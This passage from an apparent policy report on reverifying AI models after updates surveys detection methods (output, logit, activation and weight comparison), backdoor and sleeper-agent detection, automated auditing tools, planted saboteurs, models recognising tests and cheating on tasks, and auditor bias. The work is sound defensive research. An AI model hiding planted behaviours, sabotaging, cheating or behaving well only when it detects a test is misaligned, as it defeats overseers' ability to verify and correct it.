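The method also found few differences between models that differed little. The team compared a 7-billion-weight Llama model with a version trained to forget Harry Potter. None of the 135 proposed differences in personality and values passed the test. About 10 of 50 proposed differences on a set of prompts about people and other entities did, mostly because the altered model gave vaguer or less accurate answers. Testing all 200 proposed differences on three sets of prompts costs about $18, or about $0.09 each, compared with $61,000 for the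 most thorough agent suite priced earlier.

These methods are much less useful for rare behaviour. A thousand answers contain about 34 examples of a behaviour that occurs 3.4% of the time, which is enough to form a group, but they may well contain no examples of a behaviour that occurs in 1 in 1,000 answers on average.

### Comparing token probabilities

An answer shows only which tokens the model picked. The scores behind it also show which tokens became more likely without being picked. *Diff Mining*, a method by Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), takes the raw score, or logit, that each version gives to a token v and subtracts one from the other:

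Δ(v) = score in the new version − score in the old version

At each of the first 30 positions in 1,000 random web texts, the program finds the 100 tokens in the vocabulary whose scores rose most between the two versions. It then ranks tokens by how often they made the list. A model that has learned about cake baking tends to give "cake" a higher score even in texts on other subjects.

Most of the experiments used planted changes. In a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights, Diff Mining found words related to false facts about baking, even when the training data contained twice as much ordinary text as baking text. A harder test used a Llama model with 70 billion weights, whose makers had given it 52 odd preferences and then trained it to hide them. Human teams had spent tens of hours on this problem, and not all had succeeded. In a single pass, Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a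 third of the preferences, including "chocolate" for a habit of adding chocolate to unsuitable recipes.

The words found depend on the texts used. Multilingual texts brought up colour words, which pointed to a preference that affected only answers in Spanish. School mathematics problems brought up "odds", which pointed to a habit of writing probabilities as odds. The method also produces false leads. The list for the Llama model included digits and words such as "for" and "with". In other experiments, adding ordinary web text to the training data often raised the scores of pornographic words, which had nothing to do with the planted facts. Even with a relevant word such as "chocolate", someone still has to work out what it means and write a test for it.

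Kocher and colleagues also tested a more natural change by comparing an ordinary 70-billion-weight Llama model with a version trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 model. The top tokens were words like "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Okay", which fit the change but are little help in judging safety.

Diff Mining needs scores for the entire vocabulary, but not the weights. Both versions must also divide text into the same tokens. Commercial APIs do not provide complete scores, so in practice the developer would have to run Diff Mining or supply the scores.

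### Comparing activations and weights

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns one set of features from the activations of two models at once. Each feature has a strength in each model, and a feature with almost no strength in the old version may be new. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, applied the method to the training that turned a Gemma base model with 2 billion weights into a chat model. The standard crosscoder found 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat model, but many were false positives. Its training procedure penalises every non-zero strength, so it had pushed some features to zero in the base model even though that model used them too. A different procedure, which limits how many features can be active at once, produced far fewer of these errors.

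False leads can also arise because a feature's internal representation can shift during training while its meaning stays the same. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' internal workings, that a comparison may then show a difference where there is none. They add that an explanation of a model's internals confirmed at one checkpoint may not hold at another. An audit that relied on such an explanation, for example by using a detector of deceptive reasoning, would have to recheck the detector after every round of training.

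Once a verifier has the necessary access, the computing takes little time, at least for small models. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) describes a scan for weakened or missing safety training in 14 models with 1 to 9 billion weights. The scan took 10 to 40 seconds per model, and a short test with 20 harmful requests added two or three minutes. Verifiers can also reuse much of the preparation. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes a catalogue of 65,536 features, built once from four models. To add a new model, an auditor has to compute only that model's entries. Most of the two days assumed for d would therefore go to interpreting the results.

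Weight comparison needs the most access. In *Watch the Weights* (2025), Zhong and Raghunathan subtract the old weights from the new:

ΔW = W(new) − W(old)

A standard technique, singular value decomposition, then splits ΔW into separate directions and orders them by size. The largest represent the main effects of the training. While the new model runs, the method flags inputs whose activations line up with one of these directions much more closely than those of ordinary inputs do.

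One experiment tested the method on five models with planted trojans, hidden behaviours that appear only when a trigger is in the prompt. The method detected all five. When the researchers analysed the new weights alone, without subtracting the old ones, it still worked perfectly on two models. On the other three, it flagged 41%, 7% and 6% of the prompts with triggers, along with about 10% of ordinary prompts, so on two of them it did worse than random flagging. A verifier or developer should keep the old weights, because the method is much less reliable without them.

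A later paper on the same problem, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), summarises results from several methods. *Watch the Weights* flagged 56% to 100% of prompts with triggers, depending on the experiment, and at most 1% of ordinary prompts. A method that searches for triggers by running the model found 36 of 41 planted "sleeper agents" with no false positives. But a model trained to read other models' weights recovered none of 100 triggers, and an attempt with sparse autoencoders worked on toy examples but failed on realistic ones.

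Comparing weights can miss some changes. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) translates the main directions of change into words, but it covers only the matrices that write to the model's internal stream, so it misses training that alters only the matrices that read from that stream. The final report of TrojAI (2026), a research programme on trojans, explains that one common method assumes that clean and tampered weights form distinguishable patterns. But tampering is harder to detect in a model with spare capacity than in one that uses its weights fully.

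| Method | Access | Changes tested | Found | False leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output comparison (Kempf and colleagues) | Answers | Planted, 7 and 9 billion weights; natural, Gemini | One of two planted changes | Side effects, some wrongly attributed |
| Output comparison (Pope and colleagues) | Answers | Planted by prompt, Gemini; three altered models, 7 and 8 billion | All 36 personas | About 5%, by design |
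| Diff Mining | Scores for all tokens | Mostly planted, 1.7 and 70 billion | At least a third of 52 preferences | Common and pornographic words |
| Crosscoder | Activations | Natural, 2 billion | Features new to the chat model | Many of 3,176 |
| *Watch the Weights* | Both sets of weights | Planted | 56–100% of trigger prompts | At most 1% |

The success rates all come from planted changes, because no outsider has a full list of what changed in an ordinary update. None of these experiments measured how often a method detects a harmful change in an ordinary update to a frontier model.

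### Whether anyone can bound a change in advance

A verifier would save even more time with a guarantee that a given kind of update cannot change behaviour by more than a certain amount. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) looked for ways to measure or predict such changes. They asked when an altered model is different enough to count as a new one, and left the threshold to policymakers. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre published the study as outside advice, not as the Commission's position.

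Its first approach is to measure the change directly. One measure uses a capability profile, which gives a model's level in four cognitive domains. The distance between the original and the altered model is the sum of the differences:

distance = |o₁ − a₁| + |o₂ − a₂| + |o₃ − a₃| + |o₄ − a₄|

If two updates each raise the same ability by 0.3 and the threshold is 0.5, each update would pass when compared with its predecessor. But the second would fail when compared with the original, because the total change is 0.6. This is another reason to keep a fixed reference version.

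The other direct measure compares answers to individual multiple-choice questions:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would give the same answer. Suppose two versions each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. By chance, both would be right on 64% of questions and make the same mistake on about 1.3%, so they would agree on about 65.3%. If they actually agree on 85%, their similarity is (0.85 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or 0.57, where 1 means full agreement. Two versions with the same accuracy can still get a low score if they make different mistakes.

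Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the capability profile because it reflects broad changes and depends less on the choice of benchmark. But it omits the model's propensities, which matter for safety claims. They acknowledge that propensities, and so risk, can change while capabilities stay the same, and they leave a propensity profile to future work. GPT-4o became sycophantic in April 2025 without any reported loss of ability, so a capability profile might well have missed that change.

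The second approach uses proxies that are easier to measure, such as the computing power, money or data used in the alteration, or the number of bits left after quantisation. The study proposes experiments to test whether these predict behaviour. For example, researchers might reduce several models to 8, 6 and 4 bits per weight, measure how much each profile changes, and set a limit on quantisation if the relationship is reliable. A dependable proxy would reduce d to almost nothing, but researchers would need to establish one for each common method of alteration. The direction of the change matters too, because adding a skill to a model is much harder than removing one.

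Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no techniques for bounding in advance how much a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour, and they are "sceptical that these could be developed in the near future".

For small neural networks with simple tasks, there are bounds on how far a change to the weights can move the output. Formal verification software can prove that a network's output stays within a limit for every input in a given range. Suppose it has proved that a small controller's output always stays at least 0.30 below a danger level, and that rounding the weights can move the output by at most 0.05. The rounded controller then stays at least 0.25 below the danger level, and nobody needs to repeat the original proof. If the margin is too small to cover the change, incremental verification can still reuse part of the work. Many small networks consist of units that output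 either zero or their input, so the software divides the problem into cases according to which units are at zero. After a small change, most of that division is still useful, and the software only has to redo the cases whose bounds no longer hold.

This does not scale to frontier models. A network with 300 such units can have up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of active and inactive units. The software can usually rule out huge numbers of them at once, but its estimates become looser with every layer, and language models are many orders of magnitude larger. An even more basic obstacle is that the software can prove an exact claim such as "the output stays below 0.5", but nobody has an equally exact definition of "gives no useful help with a nerve agent" that covers every possible conversation.

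### Small changes with broad effects

Without a bound on an update's effects, the verifier has to judge which properties the update could have changed. Several experiments show that the natural approach, choosing tests that match the update's purpose (such as cooking tests for an update about cooking), can miss serious changes in other areas.

Pope and colleagues directly edited the weights of a Llama model with 8 billion weights to change ten facts, including one involving Tirana, the capital of Albania. The edited model then tended to bring up Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union in answers to unrelated prompts, and described entertainers as political figures. It also became more willing to justify harm or deception. A standard benchmark that asks the model yes-or-no questions about its values showed almost no change. The comparison of full answers found these effects because it was not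 limited to the edited facts. Of the 200 differences it proposed, 91 passed the statistical test.

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject can also make it misbehave on others, an effect called emergent misalignment. For example, the Qwen model that Kempf and colleagues used was fine-tuned on data about finance, but it gave harmful advice in answers to WildChat prompts, which cover many subjects and were not chosen to provoke it.

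Even the training data may give no hint of its effect. Kocher and colleagues examined a model that had learned to prefer cats after training on number sequences generated by another model. The data contained only numbers, but Diff Mining still put "cats", "kitten" and "furry" among its top 20 tokens.

All these cases undermine the second premise, that the property does not depend on the change. Incremental reverification can still work, because a broad comparison revealed the problem each time, but the verifier should compare versions on a wide range of subjects before choosing targeted tests. This makes d more important than s in the formula. A verifier who skips the comparison and tests only the declared purpose of an update saves two days but loses the main protection against surprises.

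Broad effects aren't always harmful. When Pope's team compared an 8-billion-weight Llama model with a version trained on DeepSeek's reasoning, the new version rejected harm more consistently and was more supportive of human oversight. A verifier who escalates every difference, including improvements like these, will have a high q for no benefit.

Behaviour that appears only on rare inputs is a bigger problem, because it undermines the third premise. If a model misbehaves only when the prompt contains a particular phrase, a thousand ordinary conversations will almost certainly not contain it. *Watch the Weights* can flag such a prompt when someone sends it, but when used to audit a model in advance, it can reveal only behaviours that occur in the sample of inputs used to calibrate it. Pope and colleagues also warn that their method may miss rare failures and those that an attacker would provoke.

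*When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (2026) shows that a model can pass a fixed test despite a serious loss of safety. The researchers built models that no fixed set of prompts in their audit could distinguish from the safe originals. These models behaved harmfully after a small change to their internal activations, a little harmful training or a jailbreak. The researchers present this as proof that such models are possible, not as evidence that ordinary training produces them. A verifier's targeted tests should therefore include attacks on both versions, to check whether the new one is easier to push into harmful behaviour.

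### Which changes suit the method

The method works best when the change is confined to one part of the deployed system and the verifier can examine that part separately.

| Change | Evidence that usually carries over | What needs a new test | Suitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt edit | Capabilities of the bare model | Behaviour and safeguards of the full system | Good |
| Classifier swap | All results for the unfiltered model | Resistance to attack | Good |
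| Quantisation | Upper limits on capability | Refusals and other safeguards | Moderate |
| Further training | Little, until a broad comparison is complete | Anything the comparison flags, and resistance to attack | Limited |
| New base model | Test tasks and human baselines, but no results | Every claim | Poor |

A prompt edit doesn't change the weights, and anyone with both versions of the prompt can see exactly what changed. The effects are harder to predict, as Grok's three lines and Claude Code's word limits showed, so the verifier still needs to run a short, broad test of the full system. In the earlier example of a developer who replaces the weights every 90 days and edits the prompt every 14, a two-day test for each edit gave a utilisation of 0.45. If 5% of edits also need the full 28-day evaluation, the average edit takes 3.4 days to test and utilisation rises to 0.55. The team falls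 behind if more than 27% of edits need the full evaluation.

When the classifier changes, the verifier can run saved requests and answers from earlier attacks through both the old and new versions without querying the model. Any request that only the old classifier blocked is a regression. This shows whether known attacks work again, but the new classifier may have weaknesses the old one didn't, so the verifier still has to try new attacks.

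Quantisation most likely makes a model less capable, so an upper limit on its dangerous abilities will usually still hold, but claims about its safeguards are less secure. *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models* (2026) searches for prompts on which the same model behaves differently at different precisions, including prompts that work as jailbreaks at only one precision, and reports qualitative shifts in safety behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues hold that changing the hardware or the software that runs a model cannot affect its behaviour as long as the results are identical. The token-ranking fault in Claude in August 2025 came from this kind of change, so a verifier should test whether the results are identical instead of assuming it.

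Further training is the hardest common change to test. The developer knows the data and has both sets of weights, so every comparison method is available, but neither the data nor the amount of training reliably indicates what the model has learned. A cautious verifier might carry over the earlier result after a brief round of training if a broad comparison and renewed attacks both find nothing, and plan a full evaluation after several such rounds.

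Most of the comparisons no longer work with a new base model. The verifier can't subtract weights if the two models have different architectures, and Diff Mining works only if both models use the same tokens. The verifier can still compare answers, but will find so many differences that q approaches 1. The full evaluation is then quicker and more reliable.

### What a verifier without the weights can do

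A foreign institute with only API access can compare answers, provided it collected a large, varied baseline while the old version was still available.

The choice of prompts matters more for a verifier who cannot look inside the model than for one who can. Only a few of the WildChat prompts were likely to elicit the Gemma model's assumption about the user's sex. An institute concerned about biological weapons should add borderline requests and questions about laboratory work to its general set of prompts, and repeat its main attacks on every version. AI agents could run many of these tests, which would shorten s.

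The first premise still depends on the provider's word. So a verifier without the weights can safely withdraw a claim on the basis of a comparison, since a clear difference in dangerous behaviour is a good reason to retest. Finding no difference is much weaker grounds for renewing a claim, especially one about rare behaviour or resistance to attack.

The provider could narrow this gap without handing over its model by running an agreed program on both versions and giving the verifier only the output, such as the list of tokens from Diff Mining or the inputs that a weight comparison flags. An embedded evaluator could watch the program run. Without one, the verifier would need some other assurance that the provider had used the right two models, because running the program on two copies of the old version would find no differences.

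## AI systems as evaluators

Automated auditing means using AI systems to write, run and grade safety tests of another model. It could shorten reverification considerably, because an AI system can hold hundreds of test conversations at once and grade them overnight. Its value to a verifier depends on how many flaws these systems miss and whether audits done months apart measure the same thing.

### How an automated audit works

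The best-known tool is Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025. In Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), an audit involves a target (the model under test), an auditor that talks to it, and a judge that grades the conversation. It proceeds as follows:

1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a few sentences that describe a scenario and the behaviour to look for. In one seed, a financial adviser's AI finds a file revealing that from tomorrow it must push every client into risky investments to raise fees.
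2. The auditor turns the seed into a conversation. It writes the target's system prompt, plays the user, and invents tools along with the results they return.
3. If the target refuses, the auditor can go back to an earlier point and try something else. It can also write the first words of the target's answer itself, which is called prefilling.
4. The judge picks out relevant quotations from the transcript, then writes a summary and scores the conversation from 1 to 10 on 36 dimensions, such as deceiving the user. Collecting the quotations first makes the judge less likely to invent details.
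5. The researcher sorts the transcripts by score and reads the most worrying ones.

The first release came with 111 seeds. Anthropic tried them on 14 models, using five models as auditors and the same five as judges. This produced 555 transcripts and 2,775 scores for each model tested. The scores depend on the mix of seeds, so they are useful for comparing models but mean little on their own. A verifier can use them to check that a new version is no worse than the last, but not to check that misbehaviour stays below a fixed rate.

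Bloom (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), a companion tool, measures a single behaviour in depth. One AI agent analyses a description of the behaviour, another invents scenarios that might provoke it, a third acts them out with the model being tested, and a judge scores the results. The main measure is the share of conversations that score at least 7 out of 10. The team built tests for four behaviours in a few days and ran them on 16 models, with 300 conversations per behaviour for each model, or 19,200 in all.

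Petri's third version combines the two tools and lets users adjust the auditor and the target separately. Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, to make it independent of any AI company. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes an add-on that runs the target inside real product software such as Claude Code, with the product's own system prompt and tools. This matters for reverification because the ordinary auditor writes the system prompt itself, so its tests would stay the same if a provider edited the real one.

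### How many planted flaws auditors find

Nobody has a complete list of a model's natural flaws, so researchers test auditors by planting flaws and counting how many the auditors find. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent that held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel found seven of ten planted behaviours. Another agent wrote tests for behaviours it was told about, and 88% of its tests measured what they were supposed to.

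Gupta and colleagues gave models ten odd habits through the system prompt and compared them with unaltered models, using 50 conversations each. Bloom distinguished nine of the ten pairs. The tenth habit was self-promotion, which the unaltered model turned out to show about as often. This was a fairly easy test, because Bloom was told which habit to look for.

For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained 56 versions of a Llama model with 70 billion weights, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. For each behaviour, they combined two methods of planting it with two methods of training the model not to admit it. An investigator agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model without knowing what to look for. It made ten guesses after writing 25,000 tokens, and an attempt succeeded if any guess was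 right. The agent had several sets of tools and made 16 attempts per model with each set.

The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat alone. The most useful extra tool, which had a second AI model write many text fragments for the target to continue outside the usual chat format, raised the success rate to 58.0%. Summaries of 50 Petri conversations lowered it to 30.9%. Investigators who read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often. Half of them used their questions to test ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation, which investigators without the summaries almost never raised.

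Success depended heavily on how the models were trained, averaging 51.3% across all tools on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. Nobody knows which group is more like a frontier model with a natural flaw. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that flaws planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely. But the investigator, Haiku 4.5, is one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a stronger one might do better.

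Repeating an audit helps less than these averages suggest. If each attempt had an independent 35.5% chance of finding a flaw, five attempts would find it 89% of the time. But success varied by behaviour and tool. With chat alone, the investigator found excessive concern for animals in 60 of 64 attempts, but deference to users who are wrong in only 17. With Petri's summaries, it found the first in 37 and the second in 41. A verifier therefore gains more from combining different tools than from running the same one again.

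Anthropic has also tested the audit it performs before releasing a model. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting data, and added two harmless versions. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seeds. A researcher who does this job in real audits then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs, and classified all five correctly, which random guessing would achieve one time in 32.

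Without the researcher, the system would have found only one saboteur. The judge flagged incriminating conversations with the other two, but the overall report omitted this evidence, and their average scores were no worse than those of the harmless models because the harmless models misbehaved in various minor ways. All three saboteurs would have stood out against the released Sonnet 4.5. None of them had learned to hide its sabotage, so the result shows only that the audit can find a fairly obvious problem.

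| Test | Planted flaws | Searcher | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom | 10 habits | AI, told what to look for | 9 of 10 |
| Anthropic's red-teaming agent | 10 behaviours | AI | 7 of 10 |
| AuditBench, chat only | 14 behaviours, 56 models | AI | 35.5% of attempts |
| AuditBench, best tool | 14 behaviours, 56 models | AI | 58.0% of attempts |
| Sabotage audit | 3 saboteurs | AI | 1 of 3 |
| Sabotage audit | 3 saboteurs | AI and a researcher | 3 of 3 |

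Human auditors also miss a lot. Kocher and colleagues describe a contest in which a team had to identify which of five models were deliberately underperforming on tests, and it classified only one correctly. A verifier who has the previous version of a model can help an AI auditor. In Kocher and colleagues' own experiments, an agent that could question both versions was better at guessing what the new one had learned if it also had the list of tokens from Diff Mining.

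### Replaying past conversations

OpenAI's replay method tests a new model version on conversations that users had with the old one, rather than on invented scenarios. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, with GPT-5 as the judge. The method counts known kinds of misbehaviour, and an automated auditor searches the new replies for unknown ones. The team found that this search would have revealed GPT-5.1's tendency to use web search as a calculator before the model was released, although they already knew about the behaviour when they ran the search.

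Across 60 combinations of model and misbehaviour, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, a forecast that nothing would change could also score well. The method has room to improve. If the tests had reproduced the production environment perfectly, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

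The main study left out API traffic, business accounts, the coding product Codex and conversations with attachments. It also evaluated only the model's next reply, so it is a better check on ordinary chat than on long tasks by agents.

Outsiders who replay public conversations usually can't see the model's hidden reasoning. Sheahan and Carroll found that this limitation raised the typical error only slightly, from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but made estimates of how often a model conceals its uncertainty much worse. They also ranked models from several companies by the share of replies that a judge considered misaligned. For the 11 models that also had Petri scores, both methods put 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order.

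This agreement is surprising because Petri tests for serious misbehaviour in contrived situations, while the public conversations are mostly short and mundane. The two methods may agree because both detect a general tendency to behave well. Sheahan and Carroll offer another explanation, that Petri's overall score may largely reflect common faults such as made-up facts. A verifier concerned about sabotage or deception should therefore compare versions on those dimensions, not on the overall score.

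### How much of a four-week evaluation AI can replace

Suppose that people need H working days for the parts of an evaluation that only they can do, and A days for the parts that AI could do k times faster. With AI, the evaluation takes

time = H + A / k

No published study divides an evaluation this way, so the following figures are assumptions. In an evaluation lasting 20 business days, designing the tests takes 5 days, building, running and grading them takes 11, and expert judgement and interpretation take 4. H, the part AI does not speed up, is then 9 days, and A, the part it does, is 11. If AI does its part ten times faster, the total falls to 10.1 business days, or about 14 calendar days, and it cannot fall below 9 business days however fast the AI becomes.

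For a model that changes every 21 days, this reduces utilisation from 1.33 to 0.67 and raises coverage from zero to 33%. If the old tests are still suitable after a small update, design might take one day instead of five. The whole evaluation would then take less than nine calendar days, raising coverage to 59%.

A tenfold speed-up is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Anthropic reports that an experiment on models' reasoning took more than an afternoon to build by hand and about 15 minutes to recreate with Petri, though by then the team knew what worked. Automating the grading probably saves even more time. One person reading the 2,100 transcripts in the sabotage audit at five minutes each would need 175 hours, more than four working weeks. The researcher needed two hours because the judge had already sorted them.

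Designing tests is harder to automate. In October 2025, Anthropic found that models were good at producing variations on a seed but poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch, though newer models may need less help. Some tests also need scarce material. The head of the testing company EquiStamp told Axios that a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark would require unpublished software vulnerabilities, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. One AI company suggested that its model could find new ones, but a test built that way would contain only vulnerabilities that the model can already find.

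Petri and Bloom mainly test how a model tends to behave. Testing whether a model has the capability to help someone make a biological weapon requires specialists to judge whether its answers would work in practice. The automated report also left out two saboteurs, which shows that people still need to interpret the results. Automated auditing can therefore cut the time needed to reverify behaviour to a week or two, but it helps much less with dangerous capabilities.

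### Models that recognise tests

A model that realises it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* reports that 160 audits of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview for code sabotage found no egregious scheming. By the rule of three, the rate in such scenarios is below 1.9%, but this bound does not hold if the model behaved well because it recognised the test.

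Petri's early transcripts contained many clues that the conversations were not real. Some messages were dated before the target's training data ended, so they could not be real. When the auditor played a user, its messages contained the word "curious" 233 times as often as real users' messages did.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a classifier that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages, and gave the seed scenarios more realistic detail. Together, these changes produced a median drop of 47.3% in how often Claude models stated that they were being tested. But the more realistic scenarios hid opportunities for misbehaviour among routine material, and some models never noticed them. Those models' scores for taking drastic action unasked improved, although the models may have been no safer.

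Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) later made audits more realistic still by giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. Their measure of how well audits pass for real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of reward hacking did not change significantly, so the less realistic audits had apparently measured that behaviour well enough. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* reports that more realistic user messages alone barely helped, because the harmful subject matter and odd structure of the conversations still made the audits recognisable.

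In Williams and colleagues' tests of replay, models identified replayed conversations as possible evaluations about as often as they did real conversations, and far less often than they did traditional evaluations. But replay cannot fully replace Petri, because ordinary conversations seldom contain the temptations that Petri is designed to create.

A change between versions in how often a model recognises tests is a particular problem for reverification. Suppose the old version recognises 10% of tests and misbehaves in 5%, while the new one recognises 50% and misbehaves in 3%. If neither ever misbehaves in a test it recognises, the old version misbehaves in 5/90, or 5.6%, of the tests it doesn't recognise and the new one in 3/50, or 6%, so the new version scores better without being safer. A verifier should therefore report the recognition rate alongside the misbehaviour rate. Correcting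 for recognition in this way is still rough, because models may recognise the most extreme scenarios first, and a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

### Cheating

Models can also get a high score without doing the task, for example by finding the answers or exploiting a fault in the scoring program. The result depends on how the evaluator counts these attempts. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks, cheats on 20 and fails 30. Its score is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 62.5% if the evaluator leaves those attempts out.

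None of these is the model's true ability, since it might have solved some of the 20 honestly. The first and second figures are the lower and upper limits. A cautious verifier would conclude that the test has not confirmed a claim that the model solves fewer than 60% of such tasks. A verifier comparing two versions has to apply the same rule to both and should publish all three figures, because an update that only makes a model cheat less can look like a loss of ability. An AI judge can search the transcripts for cheating, but any cheating it misses counts as success.

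### Auditors and targets from one developer

When the auditor, judge and target come from one company, they may share blind spots. A judge trained on similar data to the target might miss the target's mistakes or favor its style in scoring. Anthropic's comparison of five judges found some evidence of this. GPT-5 rated OpenAI's models as less misaligned than the other judges did, but its ratings of other companies' models were closer to the other judges' ratings. The two Claude judges' scores were the most highly correlated of any pair.

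An AI judge could favor its own developer's models, and one remedy is to use evaluators from several developers. The second version of Petri used auditors from Anthropic and OpenAI and judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI have also run their own tests on each other's public models. Sheahan and Carroll replaced their GPT-5.4 judge with OpenAI's older o3, which changed the order of only 5 of 105 pairs of models. Because both judges come from OpenAI, this result does not rule out a shared preference for its models.

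Adding judges helps only as far as their errors differ. If two judges each miss 20% of misbehaviour, 4% gets past both when their errors are independent, and 12% when their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so their errors are unlikely to be fully independent.

The model that writes the scenarios can also slant them. When Gupta and colleagues had several models write political questions, Grok 4 wrote more Democratic-slanted questions than the others, while GPT-5's were largely neutral.

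### When the auditor changes

The auditor and judge are also AI models that their providers update and retire. If a verifier tests a target in March and its successor in June with a newer auditor, a difference in the scores may come from the new target or the new auditor.

Changing the auditor can change the results substantially. Gupta and colleagues had different models run the same scenarios on a target altered to grow more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. With most auditors, the target scored about 6 points higher than the unaltered model, but with GPT-5 the gap was only 1 point. A verifier who switched to GPT-5 between two tests might have wrongly concluded that an update had removed the behavior. Petri's results from October 2025 and January 2026 are not comparable either, because Anthropic added 70 seeds, rewrote old ones and replaced the auditors and judges.

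Verifiers can separate the effect of a new auditor from that of a new target by testing the old target again with the new auditor. Suppose the old auditor found misbehavior in 12% of the old target's conversations in March, and the new auditor found it in 18% of the new target's conversations in June. If the new auditor finds 17% for the old target, five of the six points come from the change of auditor. This works only while the old target is available, so verifiers should replace the auditor and the target at different times, and overlap the old and new auditors for one round.

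A new judge is easier to check than a new auditor, because it can grade saved transcripts that the old judge has already graded. A new auditor cannot reuse old transcripts, because it has to react to the target's answers. Even an unchanged judge's scores vary, and when Anthropic had a judge score the same transcripts twice, the two sets of scores typically had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85.

An open-weight model avoids forced changes, since the verifier can keep a copy indefinitely, but it may fall behind the models it tests. An auditor model from 2026 might build scenarios that a model from 2028 immediately recognises as tests.

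### Whether a foreign verifier could accept the developer's tools

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) already tests models with Petri, a tool that a developer built. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a pre-release version and has since made Petri a major part of how it tests whether models would sabotage AI research. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the institute's Red Team now helps to develop the tool. Using Petri is much safer than accepting the developer's results, because the code is public and the institute can run it with an auditor and judge it chooses.

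A verifier should still write its own seeds and keep them secret. Petri's built-in seeds are public, so a developer could train a model to behave well on them, either deliberately or because the seeds ended up in the training data.

The verifier can test the pipeline on models with known flaws. AuditBench's models are available for download, and the verifier can add unaltered models to measure how often the pipeline raises false alarms. If the pipeline found all 14 planted flaws in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as 19%, with 95% confidence. The verifier also has to plant flaws of its own, since a developer could adjust its tools to the published flaws.

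The judge needs a separate check. Gupta and colleagues compared judges with human ratings of 40 transcripts, and the best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, reached a correlation of 0.86. With so few transcripts, the true correlation could plausibly be between about 0.75 and 0.92. The researcher in the sabotage audit read mainly conversations with high scores, so a verifier's staff should read a random sample of those the judge rated harmless. If they read 300 and find nothing wrong, the judge has probably missed misbehaviour in less than 1% of the conversations it rated harmless. Reading 300 takes 25 hours at five minutes each. To do this, the verifier needs complete transcripts, not just scores and summaries.

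Limited access may be a bigger obstacle than distrust. The three most effective tools in AuditBench continue raw text, generate the user's next message or prefill the target's answer. A verifier with only a standard chat API cannot use the first two, and some APIs also block prefilling. Without all three, the verifier would have only ordinary conversation, which found about a third of the planted flaws.

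Replay is harder for a foreign verifier to accept, because the developer supplies the private conversations and the later measurements used to check the forecasts. The developer could publish its forecasts before each release, but someone would still have to inspect the traffic data to check whether the forecasts were right. An embedded evaluator could inspect the data and publish the result without revealing any conversations.

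## Proving that the served model is the inspected one

An audit shows how one version of a model behaves, but a foreign verifier also needs to know whether customers are getting that version. Binding means showing that the model a provider serves is the one evaluators tested. Unlike statistical monitoring of an endpoint, binding requires the provider's cooperation, but it can cover changes to prompts and classifiers that may not show up in ordinary answers.

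### Hashes of weights

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. If an evaluator records the hash of the weights it tests in March, and a file on the provider's server has the same hash in June, the two files are identical.

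Comparing the hash of a provider's weights file with that of the inspected file shows only whether the two files differ, not by how much. Rounding one weight changes the hash as thoroughly as replacing the whole model. Even if the hashes match, the provider could keep the approved weights on a disk and serve something else.

The original fingerprint also has to come from a trustworthy source. Ticong points out in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that customers cannot rely on one supplied only by the service they are checking. For reverification, the natural source is the evaluator, who can compute the hash on the day of the test and include it in the report. The hash of a large model reveals practically nothing about its weights, so even a developer of closed models could allow this.

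### A signed list of components

Many updates don't change the weights, so the provider would have to hash every part of the deployed system and sign the list of hashes with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the list came from the provider and that nobody has altered it since.

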